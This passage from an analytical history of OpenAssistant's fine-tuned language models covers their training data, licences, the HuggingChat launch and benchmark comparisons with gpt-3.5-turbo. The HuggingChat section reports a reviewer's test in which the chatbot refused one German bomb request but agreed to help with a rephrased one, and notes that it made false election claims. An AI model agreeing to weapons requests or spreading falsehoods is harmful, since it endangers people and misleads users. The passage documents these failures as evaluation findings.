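The Vicuna data complicate any comparison with ChatGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna*, they consist of about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT.com, a website where people share their chats with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT wrote the assistant's side of each conversation. OASST1 has 69,614 assistant messages, including those in unfinished trees. If OpenAssistant's copy of the Vicuna data was close to the original size, SFT-7 learned from at least as many answers by ChatGPT as by volunteers, and probably many more, since a shared conversation often has several answers.

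These models were trained partly on output from the system they were meant to replace, although Köpf and colleagues had presented OASST1 as an alternative to datasets like Vicuna's. Using the Vicuna data was a reasonable way to build a better assistant, but it makes the LLaMA models an even poorer test of the volunteers' writing than SFT-4 is.

### The RLHF models

According to The Decoder, OpenAssistant said in April that it would train a LLaMA-30B model with RLHF. It posted the XOR files for RLHF-2 on 8 May in *oasst-rlhf-2-llama-30b-7k-steps-xor* (2023). The October paper compares a later version, RLHF-3, with SFT-7 on four automatic tests.

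| Test | Task | SFT-7 | RLHF-3 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Elo | writing replies that a language model prefers to others | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| LM Evaluation Harness | seven sets of language-understanding questions, averaged | 68.03 | 68.51 | not given |
| OpenAI Evals | a varied collection of tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs that work | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

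RLHF helped most on the rating that depends on a judge's preferences. If these ratings work like those in Chatbot Arena, RLHF-3's 89-point lead over SFT-7 means it would win about 63% of their matchups. Against gpt-3.5-turbo, its expected win rate would be 44%, up from 32% for SFT-7. But the judge was a language model, and length and style can bias such a model's judgments.

On the tests with more objective answers, RLHF brought no clear gain. The first two differences are tiny. The fall on HumanEval is larger, but the test has only 164 problems, so it amounts to about eight fewer working programs and could partly be chance. On these scores, RLHF did not narrow the gap to gpt-3.5-turbo in programming.

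Köpf and colleagues noted that many users found the RLHF models better at following instructions. They attributed the uneven gains partly to training the reward models on rankings of human-written replies.

That is plausible, especially for code, where a language model's typical mistakes include tidy programs that call nonexistent functions. But the same scores would also fit a simpler explanation, which is that volunteers ranked replies by reading them, and a reward model trained on such rankings may favour code that looks right whether or not it runs, whoever wrote the examples. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would have had to collect rankings of its own SFT models' replies and train again. The October paper still describes this as a plan, although Kilcher had announced the end of the project a week earlier.

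### HuggingChat

Most people who tried a LLaMA model from OpenAssistant probably never handled an XOR file. On 25 April 2023, three days after the first upload, Hugging Face opened HuggingChat, a free website that looked much like ChatGPT. According to McKay's *Meet HuggingChat, The Latest Open-Source Alternative to ChatGPT*, the site ran SFT-6, and It's FOSS (2023) linked to the same model. Hugging Face built the site and hosted the model, but OpenAssistant had trained it. VentureBeat first got this wrong and then corrected it.

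Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, introduced HuggingChat as "the first open source alternative to ChatGPT". The website's code was open source, but the model was still subject to Meta's licence, and VentureBeat reported doubts about whether anyone could use the service commercially. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "a v0 with many limitations".

Reviewers disagreed about how it compared with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *HuggingChat is an open-source alternative to ChatGPT* (2023) judged it quick and "roughly on par with GPT-3.5-turbo", but didn't describe a systematic test. The reviewer found that it refused dangerous requests less reliably in German than in English. When asked in German how to build a bomb, it called the question morally unacceptable, but when asked "Can you help me build a bomb?", it agreed and gave the useless advice to find an inconspicuous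 container and consult an expert.

The English refusals differ from the behavior of the Pythia model in the preference study, which had answered a bomb prompt with warnings and general steps. The refusals may come from training on ChatGPT's answers in the Vicuna data, but Hugging Face may also have added its own safeguards.

In TechRadar's *HuggingChat is like ChatGPT with a sense of humor*, the reviewer was less impressed with the chatbot's abilities. She enjoyed its detailed, poetic answers about free will and mythical creatures, but found it "whimsical and patchy". Questions about the chatbot itself produced error messages, and some replies contained stray code. When she repeated the words "Open Assistant", it responded as if she were another bot and asked how her training was going. She planned to return for a laugh but not to switch. ForkLog's *Hugging Face unveils open-source rival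 to ChatGPT* reported that, despite its filters, the chatbot could make false statements, including about the 2020 US presidential election.

These were short, informal trials by individual journalists, so they don't establish how good SFT-6 was. TechRadar's account is more consistent with the MT-Bench scores from two months later, in which an OpenAssistant LLaMA-30B model scored well below gpt-3.5-turbo.

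## The Falcon, Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, and the October 2023 benchmarks

Of OpenAssistant's base models, only the first LLaMA required XOR files. Falcon-40B and Llama 2, two large base models released between May and July 2023, had licences that let the team post complete fine-tuned weights, as it had done with Pythia.

### The licences for Falcon and Llama 2

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B on 25 May 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B*. The model's first licence, which TII (2023) based partly on Apache 2.0, already let anyone modify and redistribute the weights. But anyone who wanted to earn money from Falcon, or from a model built on it, needed TII's permission and by default owed TII 10% of the resulting revenue above $1 million a year. People without commercial permission had to publish their own versions under the same licence and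 include the "source", which TII defined broadly enough to cover fine-tuning data.

These terms lasted less than a week. On 31 May, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced that the model was moving to plain Apache 2.0, the licence of OpenAssistant's Pythia models. At least one of OpenAssistant's two Falcon models was made after the change, since it uses conversations exported on 2 June.

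Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. Fortune (2023) contrasted the company's open-source rhetoric with a license clause aimed at rivals. The *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* gives users a free, worldwide right to use, change and distribute the model, including commercially. Anyone who passes on the weights, or a model derived from them, must attach a copy of the agreement and keep Meta's copyright notice. The agreement also prohibits certain uses, such as developing weapons, writing malware and passing off the model's output as human.

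The clause Fortune picked out required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. That didn't affect a volunteer project like OpenAssistant, but the ban on using Llama 2 or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives could have. OpenAssistant regularly trained on other models' answers, and under this rule it could not have trained a new Pythia or Falcon model on answers from Llama 2. Llama 2 was much easier to share than the first LLaMA, but Falcon under Apache 2.0 was less restricted than either.

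### Two ways to train Falcon

OpenAssistant's two Falcon models are *falcon-40b-sft-top1-560* and *falcon-40b-sft-mix-1226*. The final numbers probably count training steps.

The team trained sft-top1 only on the top-ranked conversation threads, keeping the reply that volunteers had ranked highest wherever a conversation tree branched. This left fewer but better examples, with no machine-written dataset mixed in. After SFT-1, this is the closest OpenAssistant came to testing how well a model could do when trained on its volunteers' writing alone, and the base model was more than three times the size of Pythia-12B.

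For sft-mix, the team combined the volunteers' conversations with five other datasets. Köpf and colleagues published the number of examples from each:

| Dataset | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1, in an export of 2 June 2023 | 29,899 | 33.8% |
| Vicuna (half of the dataset) | 16,963 | 19.2% |
| Dolly | 14,250 | 16.1% |
| Code Alpaca (half of the dataset) | 9,510 | 10.8% |
| Questions and answers, apparently based on Wikipedia | 9,434 | 10.7% |
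| School mathematics | 8,351 | 9.4% |
| Total | 88,407 | 100% |

The volunteers therefore supplied about a third of the examples. Their share of the text may have been higher or lower, because a long conversation and a one-line answer each count as one example. The team named this configuration "sft9-stage2", which suggests that the model had already gone through a first stage of training on other data, as Pythia v8 and SFT-7 had.

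Besides the extra datasets, the sft-mix configuration has a setting, "top_k: 2", that appears to keep the two best replies at each branch instead of one. If the numbers in the names are steps, sft-mix also trained for about twice as long.

### Llama 2 70B

OpenAssistant's largest model was *llama2-70b-oasst-sft-v10*. A page from the model-hosting company Featherless, *OpenAssistant/llama2-70b-oasst-sft-v10* (2023), also dates it to 21 August 2023. The Swiss university EPFL helped with the training, which required splitting the model across at least 32 processors.

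Open-Assistant described two stages of training on the model card. The first was a single pass through a large set of mostly synthetic instructions and programming tasks:

- 398,223 examples from a programming collection called Megacode
- 325,616 from Orca-Chat, a filtered set of synthetic instructions
- 47,494 from a multilingual version of Dolly
- 22,236 from a further set called "oa_leet10k"

The team removed examples with replies shorter than 25 tokens, about 9% of the material. The remaining 793,569 examples contain about 376 million tokens. The team trained on them for 12,000 steps of 64 examples each.

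The team used the volunteers' work in the second stage, which it called "polishing". This stage consisted of three passes through 11,441 top-ranked threads collected up to 23 July 2023, or about 5.3 million tokens. The model could easily have memorised such a small set, so the team used dropout, which switches off a random portion of the network's internal values at each step to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them.

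Even counting all three passes, the volunteers' threads made up only about 4% of the model's fine-tuning text. They may have had more influence than that share suggests, because the last examples in training tend to shape a model's style. But most of what the model learned about following instructions and writing code probably came from synthetic data. By August, OpenAssistant was using its own dataset mainly for the last stage of fine-tuning, on models already trained on other data.

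The team trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. It also replaced its own markers for the prompter's and assistant's turns with ChatML, OpenAI's format, "due to public demand". Many chat programs already supported ChatML, so users no longer had to adapt those programs to OpenAssistant's format. ChatML also has a place for a system message, a general instruction that comes before the conversation. OpenAssistant recommended the one Meta had written for Llama 2, which contains instructions to be helpful, avoid harmful content and admit when the model doesn't know an answer.

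The new markers brought the vocabulary of an early version to 32,007 entries, which Hugging Face's server software could not divide evenly among several processors. The team fixed this by padding the vocabulary to a multiple of 128.

OpenAssistant's model card also lists scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with an average of 57.58 over seven tests. The model scored 67.7 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which LMSYS had given OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B model 56.0. Differences in how the two leaderboards ran the exam could change scores by a few points, but the improvement is far larger, and most of it comes from Meta's base model. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics problems that require several steps, OpenAssistant's model scored only 27.2.

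### CodeLlama 13B

Five days later, OpenAssistant released *codellama-13b-oasst-sft-v10*, built on Meta's programming variant of Llama 2. Featherless' *OpenAssistant/codellama-13b-oasst-sft-v10* (2023) dates the model to 26 August and lists three sources of training data: Orca-Chat, a programming collection called "bestofmegacode", and an export of the volunteers' conversations. Like the 70B model, it uses ChatML and the Llama 2 licence.

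CodeLlama differs from Llama 2 in how it keeps track of the order of tokens. Both use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that grows with a token's position. For pair number i, the rotation per token is:

`angle = θ^(−2i/d)`

Here d is the length of the list of numbers being rotated, and θ is a constant, usually 10,000 but 1 million in CodeLlama. A larger θ slows almost all the rotations, which helps the model distinguish positions that are far apart, as they often are in a long program. Software that assumed a θ of 10,000 would have rotated the numbers by the wrong angles, so users needed a recent version of Hugging Face's Transformers library or had to let the library run code supplied with the model.

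### The tests in the October paper

Neither v10 model appears in the October paper, where the newest models in the benchmark table are based on Falcon. Köpf and colleagues thanked Til Jasper Ullrich for running the table's four tests with a program called FastEval.

The LM Evaluation Harness score is based on seven sets of questions. The tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), solving everyday physical problems (PIQA), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), working out which noun a sentence refers to (WinoGrande) and answering school science questions. A model can answer by assigning a probability to each option, so the test also works on base models. Guessing would score about 36, because three of the sets have two options per question and the others usually have four.

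Vicuna Elo is closer to OpenAssistant's original preference study, but it uses a language model as the judge. OpenAI released the OpenAI Evals tasks alongside GPT-4 and invited others to add more. HumanEval gives credit only for programs that work.

| Model | LM Evaluation Harness | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | not given | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-12B SFT v8 | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
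| Falcon-40B sft-top1 | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B sft-mix | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

### Good replies and correct answers

The sft-top1 model has the highest Vicuna Elo rating in the paper, 82 points above gpt-3.5-turbo. If the ratings work like those in Chatbot Arena, it would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. Yet it solved only about 15 of HumanEval's 164 problems, while gpt-3.5-turbo solved about 118. It did no better at programming than OpenAssistant's much smaller Pythia model, and its OpenAI Evals score was less than a third of gpt-3.5-turbo's.

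Its training data probably explain this. The team had selected the replies that volunteers liked best, so the model learned to write replies that make a good impression. Köpf and colleagues noted that users found OpenAssistant's models "less robotic and more human-sounding" than commercial ones, and praised their creative writing. Those qualities help when a judge compares two replies, but they don't help a model write working code. The judge may also have favoured longer replies.

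The mixed recipe partly reversed this pattern. sft-mix scored 0.44 on OpenAI Evals, compared with 0.26 for sft-top1, but its Elo rating was 139 points lower. This put it below gpt-3.5-turbo, against which its expected win rate was about 42%. Its HumanEval score was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for sft-top1, a difference of six or seven programs. That could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that Code Alpaca improved the model's programming.

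Köpf and colleagues concluded that mixing data sources can easily change the kind of model produced. That is probably right, although the recipes also differed in how many replies they kept and perhaps in training time, so the added datasets may not explain the whole change. They suggested that the rankings were inconsistent either because automatic tests may be unsuitable for language models or because the models may have different strengths. The second explanation is better for HumanEval, because a program's success doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

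The base model also affects benchmark scores. In a comparison by Epoch AI, Falcon-40B scored 37% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while a Meta model from February 2023 scored 58%. TII had earlier advertised Falcon-40B as the best model on Hugging Face's leaderboard, ahead of LLaMA. The BBH gap may help explain why OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B model SFT-7 beat both Falcon models on OpenAI Evals (0.52) and HumanEval (0.20), despite trailing them on the LM Evaluation Harness.

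### Did the models consistently improve on their base models?

In the October 2023 abstract, Köpf and colleagues reported "consistent improvements on standard benchmarks" over the base models, and they repeated the claim in the results. Only the LM Evaluation Harness scores can support this claim, because they left the base models out of the other three tests, which require a model to follow instructions.

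| Chat model | Score | Base model in the comparison | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B SFT v8 | 60.28 | Pythia-12B | 60.33 | −0.05 |
| Falcon-40B sft-top1 | 74.04 | Falcon-40B | 72.29 | +1.75 |
| Falcon-40B sft-mix | 74.40 | Falcon-40B | 72.29 | +2.11 |
| LLaMA-30B SFT-7 | 68.03 | LLaMA-65B | 67.24 | +0.79 |

The Pythia model is a counterexample to the claim. A difference of 0.05 points is too small to show that fine-tuning did harm, but it isn't an improvement, even though v8 had two rounds of training on a wide range of data.

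OpenAssistant's LLaMA model and its RLHF version both beat a base model twice their size. The paper gives no score for LLaMA-30B itself, so readers can't tell how much OpenAssistant's training added.

Falcon is therefore the only base model with a measured gain. The sft-top1 result is the most useful evidence for the volunteers' data, since the other models in the table were also trained on Vicuna and other sources. Its gain of 1.75 points is modest, but on this test the model trained on the volunteers' best threads scored nearly as well as the one trained on the broader mixture.

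### After the last release

The team published no more models in the two months between CodeLlama and Kilcher's announcement that the project was over. According to Willison, the organisers declared victory because other groups had used their dataset in training. LAION directs visitors to OASST2, a final, larger release of the conversations on Hugging Face.

The models remained available, but an undated count on the 70B model's card shows 1,108 downloads in a month, a tiny fraction of the figure for the much smaller SFT-4. The 70B model needed far more memory than SFT-4, which could run on modest hardware, and it competed with Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

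Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier.
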